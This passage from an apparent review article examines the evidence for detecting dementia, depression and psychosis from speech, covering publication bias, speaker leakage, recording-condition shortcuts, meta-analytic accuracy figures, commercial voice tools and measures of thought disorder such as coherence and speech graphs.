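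They blame publication bias and overfitting. Publication bias needs no mistake by anyone. Suppose ten research groups each build a model that is right about 70 percent of people, and each tests its model on 56 people of its own. Chance alone will spread their results, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{56}} \approx 0.06$$

On average, the highest accuracy measured among the ten groups will be about 0.79. If each group had tested 1,000 people, it would be about 0.72. Groups that measure high accuracy are more likely to publish, so published small studies tend to report figures that are too high by chance.

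Overfitting is easy to overlook when researchers select features using the whole dataset and only then run cross-validation. ComParE, a popular set of voice measures, contains 6,373 features. If none had any connection with dementia, about 320 would still differ between patients and controls at the usual 5 percent significance level. A model built on those 320 would get good cross-validation results from noise, because data from the people in each test group was used to choose the features. Overfitting can also build up slowly across studies when hundreds of papers reuse one dataset, because each new team starts from whatever worked on it before.

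Reported accuracy may also fall as samples grow because small studies recruit clear-cut patients, while large ones recruit a more varied group who are harder to classify. A regression across published studies can't rule this out. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* drew samples of different sizes from a single collection of brain scans. Small samples still carried a higher risk of misleading estimates, mainly because of small test sets rather than small training sets. Even a test set of 100 people reduced the risk. The same arithmetic applies to small test sets of speech.

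E-DAIC's official test set has only 56 people, and Ishikawa and Duke measured how reliably it ranks models. They built 96 versions of a depression classifier from eight combinations of inputs (sound, video, text and a language model's score), two ways of merging a person's turns into one set of numbers, and six learning methods. They scored every version by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set, then again on the official test set.

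The version that did best in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test, and the test winner had ranked 41st in cross-validation. None of the top three versions in cross-validation were in the top three on the test. Ishikawa and Duke also redrew the 56 test participants at random 4,000 times, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked all the versions each time. The test winner came first in only 32.3 percent of these redraws, and the 95 percent range of its rank was 1st to 19th.

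The official test is still somewhat informative. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, and about three quarters of all pairs of versions were in the same order in both. The test can separate poor models from decent ones, but it can't identify the best of the decent ones, which is what papers usually claim to do. The rankings differ partly by chance and partly because the mix of interviewers differs between the training and test data.

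Many researchers don't report results on a separate test set. Of the 66 studies that Danylenko and Unold assessed, only 20 did. The others reported results on the validation set, which researchers often also use to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep. Of the 66 studies, 54 relied on a single run, although the result of a run depends on random choices. Sha and colleagues ran a simple classifier 50 times, changing only the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Their classifier labels each person like the most similar people in the training set, which involves no randomness, so the variation probably came from which people were assigned to the test set. A researcher who tried a few seeds and reported only the best result could therefore overstate the classifier's accuracy.

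Reviews can repeat the overestimates in the studies they cover. Berisha and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues both took the best-performing model from each study, so their averages leave out the models that performed worse.

The first remedy is to make every choice using only the training data and to use the test set once. Ishikawa and Duke did this for their main E-DAIC result, the macro-F1 of 0.723, by leaving out one person at a time. They believe it is the highest result reported under those rules, and it is lower than many figures from the official split. Researchers can also repeat the whole procedure with different splits and publish the spread. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) proposes fitting a learning curve to a field's results to estimate what accuracy is realistic once the bias is removed.

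Berisha and colleagues advise teams with only tens of participants not to train a model on diagnoses. They suggest building measures of particular signs instead, such as talking around a word one can't find. Anyone can check such a measure against the recording, and some of the data can come from healthy speakers, who are much easier to recruit. This approach would produce fewer striking accuracy figures, but a larger share of them would be confirmed in new samples.

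### The same speaker in training and test

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training. In speech research, it usually happens when researchers cut each interview into short segments and divide the segments at random into training and test sets. The same person then appears in both sets. Since every segment from that person has the same label, a model can label the test segments correctly by recognising the voice.

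Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect in DAIC-WOZ. They cut the speech of the 189 participants into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 people. Half of the segments from those 38 people formed the test set. They trained each model twice, on 5,117 segments each time, and used the same test set for both versions. The first training set came entirely from the other 151 people. The second included 714 segments from the 38 test speakers, taken from different parts of their interviews than the test segments.

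The table shows results for models built on wav2vec 2.0, a neural network already trained on large amounts of speech. "Frozen" means that the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the network, and "fine-tuned" means that they also adjusted the network itself. Adversarial training penalises a model for keeping information that identifies the speaker.

| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, shared speakers | Speakers identified (shared) |
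|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| Frozen, adversarial | 57.6% | 75.9% | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuned, adversarial | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |

Having the same speakers in the training and test data raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 39 percentage points. On new speakers, its accuracy was 58.7 percent. In the whole dataset, 70 percent of participants were not depressed. If the proportion was similar among the 38 test speakers, labeling everyone as not depressed would have been more accurate than any of the four models was on new speakers.

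Yeh and colleagues conclude that information about depression and speaker identity is entangled in these models. In their table, the frozen model identified speakers slightly better than the fine-tuned one, but its depression detection improved much less when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. This suggests that a model must be able to memorise each speaker's label, as well as recognise the voice, to benefit much from this overlap. Results from the study's other two model families also support this, but they are weaker evidence because some of their macro-F1 scores are higher than the accuracy, which is arithmetically impossible in a yes-or-no task.

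Sharing speakers between the training and test sets of DAIC-WOZ does not show how well a model would track returning patients, because the dataset has only one interview and one label per person. One defence of shared speakers is that clinics see the same patients repeatedly, so a model in use would often have been trained on a patient's earlier speech. Yeh and colleagues call this the repeated-diagnosis scenario. But a clinic wants to know whether a patient has become depressed since the last visit, and a model that had memorised the old label would repeat it.

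Danylenko and Unold ran a similar experiment on severity. They set aside a fifth of the DAIC-WOZ participants and trained models on the rest using cross-validation, splitting the data either by participant or by utterance. For models trained on voice, the leakage from splitting by utterance cut the mean absolute error on the validation data from 4.98 points to 3.60. On the people set aside, it raised the error from 5.00 to 5.37, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. For transcripts, the validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51, which was not statistically significant. The drop was probably smaller because a few sentences identify a person less reliably than the sound of their voice does.

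The number of published results affected by leakage is uncertain. Danylenko and Unold found it in at least 6 of the 66 studies they reviewed, or 9 percent. Another 16 described their data too poorly to tell. Sha and colleagues counted 12 of 25 voice studies, but they included studies "at high risk" as well as proven cases. They flagged two of the 12 only because the training and validation error curves looked suspiciously similar.

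The studies that Sha and colleagues flagged for leakage had an average accuracy of 0.82, and the other 13 averaged 0.80. If leakage were the main reason for high accuracy, the gap should be wider. Leakage does seem to matter for the highest figures, since three of the four studies with an accuracy of 0.94 or more were flagged. For the rest, either some leakage went undetected or other causes inflate accuracy just as much.

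To find out how much accuracy remains without such errors, Sha and colleagues tested models on Bridge2AI, a larger American collection of voice recordings. Of the 773 participants with a depression score, 100 counted as depressed. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had an accuracy of 0.78 and a Youden's J of 0.01. Answering "no" for every participant would have had an accuracy of 0.87. None of their other models did much better than the random forest. This is a serious negative result for detecting depression from the voice, but it is not conclusive, because the simpler classifiers used only eleven acoustic measures and no model used the participants' words.

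Researchers can prevent speaker leakage by splitting the speakers into training and test sets before cutting up the recordings. Readers need to be able to check that this was done, but only 10 of the 66 studies in the review by Danylenko and Unold had public code. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* argues that leakage persists across many sciences partly because the usual reporting checklists don't address it.

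### Diagnosis from silence

A model can classify new speakers accurately without having learned anything about the illness if some feature of the recordings correlates with the diagnosis. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in the Pitt corpus. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious movements.

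In one study, wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned on recorded picture descriptions, with nobody appearing in both the training and test sets. Using the first 35 seconds of each recording, the model was 97.2 percent accurate. This was suspiciously high, because the same method reached only about 80 percent on cleaned versions of the corpus and on a set of Mandarin recordings. When the model was trained on only the silences, joined together with all speech removed, its accuracy was 98.9 percent.

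In another test, a model trained on the participants' speech and applied to the examiners' speech correctly identified whether an examiner was talking to a person with dementia 83.1 percent of the time. The two groups' recordings evidently differ in background noise or some other recording condition, and the model had learned to detect the difference.

People with Alzheimer's disease hesitate more as they search for words, but this doesn't explain the model's accuracy on the silences. Liu and colleagues gave the model no information about how long each pause lasted. The joins between the silences might have left some trace of the pattern of pausing, but a further experiment makes that unlikely. The researchers reduced the steady background noise and evened out the volume, neither of which alters the timing of pauses, and accuracy on the silences fell from 98.9 to 63.1 percent. About 63 percent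 of the participants had dementia, so the model did no better than if it had answered "dementia" every time. Silences from the Mandarin recordings were also of no use for prediction.

A study that times or counts pauses is more reliable than one that feeds raw sound into a neural network. Even so, it should measure the pauses with a method that background noise doesn't affect.

Speech does carry information about dementia, since accuracy on the full recordings was still 82 percent after the clean-up, well above 63 percent. The shortcut had added about 15 points, which matters when reading older papers. Liu and colleagues cite a model that was 94.2 percent accurate on the original Pitt sound files, but the audio-only models they list for the cleaned sets score between 73 and 79 percent.

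Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same fault in five other collections. They trained classifiers on the whole recording, on the silences alone, and on the first second alone. In most of the collections, the participant usually isn't speaking in the first second. The table gives the range of weighted F1 across three sets of acoustic features, before noise reduction. The stuttering collection has no healthy speakers, so the classifiers for that collection predicted where the recording took place.

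| Collection | Task | First second | Silence | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 |

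Classifiers did no better with the full E-DAIC recordings than with a second of near silence. This mainly shows that the full recording adds little, and it is poor evidence that depression can be detected from the silences. The scores are weighted F1, which can be high for a model that favours the larger group. By Jouaiti and Ma's count, 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would score about 0.66. (With the corrected count of 86, it would score about 0.56.) The silence scores range from 0.60 to 0.74, including the versions with noise reduction, so some are below 0.66 and some above. The Pitt corpus has a different fault, because the classifier there found a strong signal that had nothing to do with the illness, while in E-DAIC it found hardly any signal.

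Evidence of a real shortcut is stronger in Neurovoz, where the groups are almost equal in size and always giving the same answer would score only about 0.35. Models using only silence scored 0.65 or more, although according to the protocol all participants were recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment. Noise reduction lowered the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62. TORGO has the highest silence scores of the four diagnostic tasks, but it has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains just three. MDVR-KCL is the exception, because the full recordings clearly beat silence on all three sets of features, as they should if the speech itself matters, but that collection is small too.

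Such shortcuts can arise from differences in where recordings are made. In the stuttering recordings, a classifier could identify the location from silence alone, with a weighted F1 of up to 0.89. If a hospital records its patients in the clinic and the healthy volunteers in a university laboratory, a model can separate the two groups by recognising the room, and so appear to detect the disease. Jouaiti and Ma note that their results don't identify the cues or prove that speech is uninformative.

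The best protection is to record both groups in the same rooms, with the same equipment and over the same period. For existing collections, researchers can train a model on the silent parts of the recordings and check whether it does better than always giving the same answer. Noise reduction helped with the Pitt corpus but does not reliably fix the problem. In TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma found that the classifier relied heavily on loudness, which depends on the distance to the microphone. After they evened out the loudness, a classifier trained on the silences still scored 0.92.

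Models can also use differences between participants as shortcuts. The Pitt participants with dementia were older than the controls, so a model that can detect age from speech will have an advantage. Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024) warn in *Revealing Confounding Biases* that a single overall score can misrepresent how well such models work. Splitting the results by age shows whether a model can still tell patients from controls of the same age. Working from transcripts removes background noise, but the interviewer's questions, if included, can still reveal the diagnosis.

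## Depression in interviews and clinical text

Without a shortcut, a model must detect depression from what people say and how they say it. The best-known sign is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". One explanation is that depression turns attention inward. Zhang and colleagues report that Cariola and colleagues found this sign in conversations between mothers and their children, where mothers with depression also used more words about the present. The other common sign is a high share of negative emotion words. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a synthesis of data from several laboratories in which both signs appeared across different kinds of speech and writing.

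First-person pronoun use can be a consistent sign of depression and still be too weak to identify individuals. Ren and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to analyze these pronouns in context, in messages between 94 people and their online therapists. Fisher and colleagues list the AUC as only 0.64.

Slow speech is the most consistent vocal sign of depression. Tao and colleagues cite a study of remote recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch in which people with more severe depression spoke more slowly. Other reported signs are longer pauses, less variation in pitch, and tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Average pitch is a poor indicator. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, a meta-analysis, found it only 1.82 Hz lower in people with depression, a difference that was not statistically significant. For someone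 whose voice averages 120 Hz, that is about a quarter of a semitone. A voice with a normal average pitch can still sound flat if its pitch varies little.

The signs also depend on the topic. In a study of 118 people that Tao and colleagues describe, those with higher depression scores used more words than others when telling positive and negative stories, but not neutral ones. Tao and colleagues tested 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them with depression. Their model combined the sound of a passage read aloud with the sound of interview answers, and it did better when the interview questions were about positive or negative topics than neutral ones. The best F1 was 0.896, but with so few people the exact figure means little. The signs can also vary between groups of speakers. The Donders Institute's *The language of depression isn’t universal* describes a social media study in which negative themes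 were associated with depression in White users but not in Black users.

### Pooled accuracy

Researchers usually combine many signs, and two reviews have pooled the results. Fisher and colleagues posted their review as a preprint in November 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in 2026. The preprint included 129 results, 73 of them from the DAIC family of interviews. Ishikawa and Duke, who cite the journal version, give the total as 131, also with 73 from DAIC.

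The preprint pools one result per dataset, which leaves 50 independent studies. The popularity of the DAIC interviews therefore affects the averages below less than it affects what researchers know about depression.

| Measure | Studies | Pooled value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Positive predictive value | 28 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 33 | 0.76 | 0.68–0.83 |
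| AUC | 14 | 0.79 | 0.70–0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 16 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.78 |

Unequal group sizes probably account for part of the gap between pooled accuracy and pooled balanced accuracy. For example, Oh and colleagues analysed interviews with 77 Korean psychiatric patients, of whom 60 had depression and 17 had other illnesses. Sensitivity was 0.96, but specificity was 0.25. Accuracy was 0.79, barely above the 0.78 that calling every patient depressed would give, and balanced accuracy was 0.61.

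Both pooled figures are probably also too high, because Fisher and colleagues took the best model from each study, which favours lucky results. Pooling more studies doesn't remove this bias, since it is in the same direction in every study.

The confidence intervals are for the average accuracy across studies, and individual studies vary far more. Fisher and colleagues pooled accuracy as the log of the odds of being right, with an average of 1.39 (an accuracy of 0.80) and a variance between studies of 0.471. A new study's true accuracy should therefore usually lie within $1.39 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.471}$ on that scale, or between 0.51 and 0.94 when converted back to accuracy. Because this range is so wide, the average of 0.80 is a poor prediction of how a given model will do in a given clinic.

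The kind of text was the only factor that explained a significant part of this variation, and it explained just 13.6 percent. Pooled accuracy was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions, and 0.70 for conversations with a therapist, though only two studies contributed to the last figure. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood bring out clearer signals.

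### What an effect size of 0.605 means

Besides restricting the labels they accepted, Zhang and colleagues excluded studies based entirely on public datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. That left 15 models from 11 studies. They report a pooled correlation, $r$, of 0.605, with a confidence interval from 0.498 to 0.693. To get it, they first turned each model's sensitivity and specificity into an odds ratio:

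$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The usual conversion to a correlation, for groups of equal size, is

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\ln(\text{OR}), \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

An $r$ of 0.605 converts back to an odds ratio of about 16, the same as for a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues expect $r$ in future studies to fall between 0.140 and 0.851, which converts to a sensitivity and specificity between 0.56 and 0.95.

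An $r$ of 0.5 or more is conventionally considered large, but a model can reach that without being useful. The Korean model, which Zhang and colleagues also included, has an odds ratio of 8, equivalent to an $r$ of about 0.5 by the formula above. Yet it wrongly flagged three quarters of the patients without depression.

The two reviews agree closely, but about half of the 11 studies are in both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have counted one group of people three times. They treat three models by Munthuli and colleagues as coming from separate samples of 80 Thai speakers, while Fisher and colleagues list 80 participants for the whole study. All three models did well, and they are three of the five that used embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues' finding that embeddings beat older features such as word counts (0.741 versus 0.514) is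 based on very few people.

By contrast, Fisher and colleagues found that pooled accuracy was highest, at 0.86, for features based on word categories and similar linguistic measures, and that older classifiers did as well as transformers. But the 0.86 comes from only five studies. Studies of this kind in the review include one by Smirnova and colleagues that reports an accuracy of 0.99 without making clear how it was cross-validated. It is hard to conclude from either review that one type of model is better.

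Neither review found that larger studies reported lower accuracy, a pattern Berisha and colleagues found in dementia research. This is some evidence that the good results aren't explained by small samples, though 15 models are too few to rule out that explanation.

### Therapy messages and other large samples

Some of the highest figures come from small sets of interviews. Fisher and colleagues list an AUC of 0.99 for a study of 78 Chinese speakers by Zou and colleagues, and 0.91 for a study of 166 Korean speakers by Shin and colleagues. *Comparing emotion feature extraction approaches for predicting depression and anxiety* (Burkhardt, Pullmann and colleagues, 2022) used a far larger and more natural sample, the messages that 6,551 patients exchanged with their therapists. The researchers measured the emotions in the text and counted words in psychological categories, then trained a random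 forest to predict PHQ-9 results from both. The AUC was 0.67 on 1,638 patients who were not in the training data. The model identified 45 percent of the depressed cases, and 61 percent of the cases it flagged were depressed.

Sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. Rutowski and colleagues tested a language model on answers to an app's questions about subjects such as work and home. The study had about 11,000 participants, and the model still reached an AUC of 0.82, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75.

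Depression is probably harder to predict from therapy messages for two other reasons. Everyone in the sample had sought therapy, so the model had to separate more depressed patients from less depressed ones. Shin and colleagues compared patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier. Patients write to a therapist about whatever is on their minds, including appointments and family arguments, while an interviewer can ask everyone about sleep and mood. A clinic monitoring its patients' messages should expect results closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

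### The strict result on E-DAIC

Ishikawa and Duke combined a classifier with a language model and reached a macro-F1 of 0.723 on E-DAIC, holding out each participant in turn. This is the best current reference point for interviews. Labeling every participant as not depressed would score about 0.41.

The combined model identified 54 of the 86 depressed participants, a sensitivity of 0.63, and correctly classified 155 of the other 189 as not depressed, a specificity of 0.82. Its balanced accuracy of 0.72 is close to the pooled 0.71 in the review by Fisher and colleagues. Without the language model's estimate, the classifier identified only 43 of the 86, and its AUC of 0.647 was slightly below the figure for therapy messages. Adding sound and video did not consistently improve the combined model.

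Many of the DAIC studies in the review report F1 scores above 0.80. Most of them used the small official test sets, where rankings are unstable, and some let information leak from the test data. The strict result is also imprecise. With 86 depressed participants, chance alone makes the sensitivity uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

### Voice tools tested on new people

Companies are already developing voice-based tools for clinics. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested one made by Kintsugi, which employed three of the five researchers. They recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each filled in the PHQ-9 and spent at least 25 seconds answering the question "How was your day?" The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456.

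Sensitivity was 0.713 and specificity 0.735, but these figures exclude 920 people for whom the tool gave no answer and recommended further evaluation. It gave a correct answer for about 58 percent of the whole test group. More than 45 percent of the sample scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for depression, as did 69 percent of those the tool flagged. If only 8.6 percent of the sample had been depressed, the American rate that Mazur and colleagues cite, about 20 percent of those flagged would have been depressed.

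The tool found 74 percent of depressed women but only 59 percent of depressed men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it needs more training on men, who made up 27 percent of the training data. However, specificity was higher for men (0.84 versus 0.69), and balanced accuracy was about 0.72 for men and 0.71 for women. The tool seems to separate depressed from healthy people about equally well in both sexes but to flag women more readily, so a lower threshold for men might remove much of the difference in detection rates.

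The model was tested on new people, but they came from the same online recruitment as the people it was trained on. Johansen (2025), in *Vocal Recognition of Depression?*, asks readers of the study to consider how this differs from testing in a completely different population. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, tested an open-source Kintsugi model on different populations. The model had been trained on about 35,000 people, and they applied it unchanged to the DAIC interviews and to recordings of 136 pregnant women.

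Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a tool from the company Ellipsis Health on real calls between health plan members and their case managers. The tool uses words as well as sound. The case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions during the calls, and the researchers removed that part before the model analysed the rest. The company received the 671 test calls without the scores.

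| Tool | People tested | Questionnaire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi Voice | 3,536 online volunteers (uncertain results left out) | PHQ-9 | Sensitivity 0.71, specificity 0.74 |
| Ellipsis Health | 671 health plan members | PHQ-8 | AUC 0.79–0.83, depending on the cutoff |
| Kintsugi open-source model | 219 E-DAIC participants | PHQ-8 | AUC 0.71 |
| Kintsugi open-source model | 136 pregnant women | PHQ-8 | AUC 0.51 |
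| Kintsugi open-source model | The same 136 women | Modified Edinburgh scale | AUC 0.65 |

The result for health plan members is the most encouraging because the calls were ordinary conversations. But the language part of the model used both sides of each call, and a case manager who has just heard that someone is severely depressed may talk to them differently. Cutting out the questionnaire doesn't remove any such difference. The model's severity estimates were also rough, missing the true PHQ-8 score by 4.06 points on average. Guessing the average score for everyone would miss by about 4.8 points if the scores were roughly bell-shaped.

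In the same recordings of the same pregnant women, the Kintsugi model did no better than chance against the PHQ-8 but somewhat better against a version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. Wiley and colleagues attribute this to the PHQ-8's questions about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy changes regardless of mood. The model's scores did correlate more with crying (0.26) and sadness (0.21) than with fatigue (0.11). The explanation is plausible but needs a second study, because only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for the 17 items tested, and the researchers had not planned to compare the questionnaires. They had also altered the Edinburgh scale's answer options, so its usual cutoffs may not apply.

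The type of speech also seemed to affect accuracy. The AUC against the Edinburgh scale was 0.65 when the women talked about their pregnancies and 0.54 when they read a set passage aloud. A model that Wiley and colleagues trained on the pregnant women's own recordings did no better than chance against the PHQ-8. With a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.38, it flagged depressed and non-depressed women at almost the same rate.

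None of these studies compared a tool with a diagnostic interview, but a Kintsugi trial does, using a version of the SCID, according to the trial listing site DecenTrialz. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists 1,000 participants, a start date of March 2025 and a completion date of October 2025 for the main measurements. Text-based tools have also rarely been studied in clinic patients. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* covers ten depression screening studies, only three of them from clinical settings.

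### Tracking one person over time

Distinguishing depressed people from healthy people is a different task from detecting that one person is getting worse. A model may classify someone who has always spoken slowly as depressed at every visit, while a fast talker may slow down a great deal and still sound healthy. Fisher and colleagues warn that the features of language that change within a person may differ from those that distinguish one person from another.

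The accuracy of a single estimate doesn't settle how well a model measures change. Suppose its errors in estimating a severity score have a standard deviation of $s$, and the errors for the same person on two occasions have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the estimated change then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If $s$ is 5 points, roughly the error of earlier systems on the DAIC interviews, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the error in the estimated change is about 7 points, more than the width of a severity band on the PHQ-8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the model misjudges the person's natural voice in the same way each time, most of the error cancels and about 3 points remain. A model that is mediocre at comparing people could therefore be either good or useless at tracking change in one person, depending on how strongly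 its errors are correlated.

A model that predicts changes in symptoms should be compared with a rule that predicts no change since the last questionnaire, and its predicted changes should correlate with the real ones. A small error in the predicted change is not enough, because when few people's symptoms change, a model that gives each person the same score every time will also have small errors.

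Few studies have tested whether language tracks changes in a person's depression over time. Burkhardt and colleagues had about two observations per patient, but their AUC of 0.67 combines differences between patients with changes within them. In the study by Ren and colleagues, each person contributed observations to both the training and test sets. Even with that advantage, the AUC was only 0.64, and it doesn't separate changes in a person from their usual level.

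Nobles and colleagues compared text messages from different periods in the lives of 33 people. Their model distinguished periods of suicidal thoughts or attempts from periods of depression without them, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.56. The result could still partly reflect differences between people, because someone who was suicidal for much of the study would contribute many messages from suicidal periods.

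Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, describe most existing research as cross-sectional, measuring people at only one point in time. They plan to analyse voice and speech from medical interviews to diagnose major depression and to monitor patients who have it. *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms* describes a study of Japanese call centre workers with a design suited to monitoring. The researchers used voice recordings from the workers' calls to customers and asked the workers to complete a depression questionnaire at the start and after 4, 8 and 12 weeks. Only 65 of the 240 operators they approached took part, and the study excluded anyone who had been to hospital for a mental disorder, so the data may contain few large changes in mood for a model to detect.

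## Psychosis and schizophrenia

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person may hear voices that others don't, or hold to false beliefs despite evidence against them (delusions). Schizophrenia is the best-known psychotic disorder. One symptom clinicians look for is disordered speech, which they call formal thought disorder because it concerns the form of a person's talk, or how one idea leads to the next. Someone who describes a delusion in orderly sentences may have no formal thought disorder.

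Thought disorder takes several forms. A speaker may jump between subjects with no clear link (derailment) or drift away from the question (tangentiality). Others say very little, or talk at length but convey little. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and a measure that detects one form can miss the others.

### Coherence

The most popular measure is coherence, the average cosine between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a sentence is about animals and one for how much it is about money.

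| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| My dog barked all night. | (5, 0) |
| I took the dog to the bank. | (4, 3) |
| The bank charges high interest. | (0, 5) |

To get the cosine, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. All three embeddings here have a length of 5, so

$$\cos(S_1,S_2)=\frac{5\times4+0\times3}{5\times5}=0.8, \qquad \cos(S_2,S_3)=\frac{4\times0+3\times5}{5\times5}=0.6$$

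The passage's coherence is 0.7, the average cosine between adjacent sentences. Yet the cosine between the first and third sentences is 0, because the speaker moved from dogs to interest rates in two plausible steps. Some researchers therefore also calculate second-order coherence, which compares sentences separated by one other sentence. If the speaker had left out the middle sentence, ordinary coherence would also be 0, as one would expect in derailment.

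Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, represented each word as an embedding of 300 to 400 numbers and averaged the embeddings over each phrase. They checked their coherence measure on chapters from six classic books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and coherence fell as they moved more sentences out of place.

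The results are less consistent in people. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of people at high risk of psychosis. Three found lower coherence than in healthy people, one found that most of the high-risk group had normal coherence, and one found higher coherence. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (Tang, Spilka and colleagues, 2025) found that patients with worse thought disorder produced sentences that were closer in meaning to each other. Repetition is one possible reason, since a person who says the same sentence ten times gets the maximum coherence score of 1.

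### Speech graphs and grammar

A speech graph records only the order of words, not their meaning. Each different word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to the next one spoken. In the sentence "I saw a dog and the dog saw me", the speaker returns to "dog" and "saw", so the arrows form loops. The words "saw", "a", "dog", "and" and "the" make up the largest strongly connected component, because each can be reached from any of the others by following the arrows. "I" is outside it because no arrow leads to it, and so is "me" because no arrow leaves it. Someone who says little, or never returns to an earlier word, produces a graph with small components.

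Morgan, Diederen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*, compared 12 language measures in 16 patients with a first episode of psychosis, 25 people at high risk and 13 healthy people. When describing pictures, the patients had lower coherence and less connected speech graphs than the healthy group. Coherence and graph connectedness were not significantly associated, so they may capture different problems. Patients and healthy people differed most on a simpler measure, the average similarity between each sentence and a standard description of the picture.

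The choice of task affected these results. When participants talked freely for ten minutes, neither coherence nor graph connectivity differed significantly between patients and healthy people. The groups differed when they retold a story, but none of the differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for working memory. The measures may partly reflect how well people can hold a story in mind.

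To measure grammar, researchers use software that labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. They measure sentence length and count words such as "which" that introduce a clause, as well as pronouns that refer to nobody the speaker has named. Three studies in the review by Zhang, Carrió and colleagues found simpler grammar in people at high risk of psychosis. But Tang and colleagues found simpler speech only in patients with worse negative symptoms, such as flat emotion and withdrawal. Patients with worse thought disorder used more subordinate clauses, so a classifier that treats simple grammar as a sign of psychosis could miss them.

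Language measures distinguish patients from healthy volunteers reasonably well. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes a study of 133 Spanish speakers by Figueroa-Barra and colleagues, in which accuracy was 86 percent. But clinicians seldom need help making this distinction, and predicting who will develop psychosis would be more useful.

### Forecasting psychosis

Most people at clinical high risk, who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, do not develop a psychotic disorder. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues cite rates of 29 to 36 percent within three years. If clinics could identify the people who will develop one, they could concentrate treatment on them.

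Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 in New York who were at high risk of psychosis. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers followed participants for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis, 3 to 16 months after the interview. The classifier used three features of each interview: the lowest coherence between any two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". These three values placed each participant at a point in three-dimensional space. The classifier drew a convex hull, the smallest solid without dents that encloses a set of points, around the people who had not developed psychosis, and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it.

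The language-based classifier reportedly predicted correctly whether each of the 34 people would develop psychosis. A classifier using clinicians' symptom ratings was 79 percent accurate, which is lower than the 85 percent accuracy of predicting that nobody would develop psychosis.

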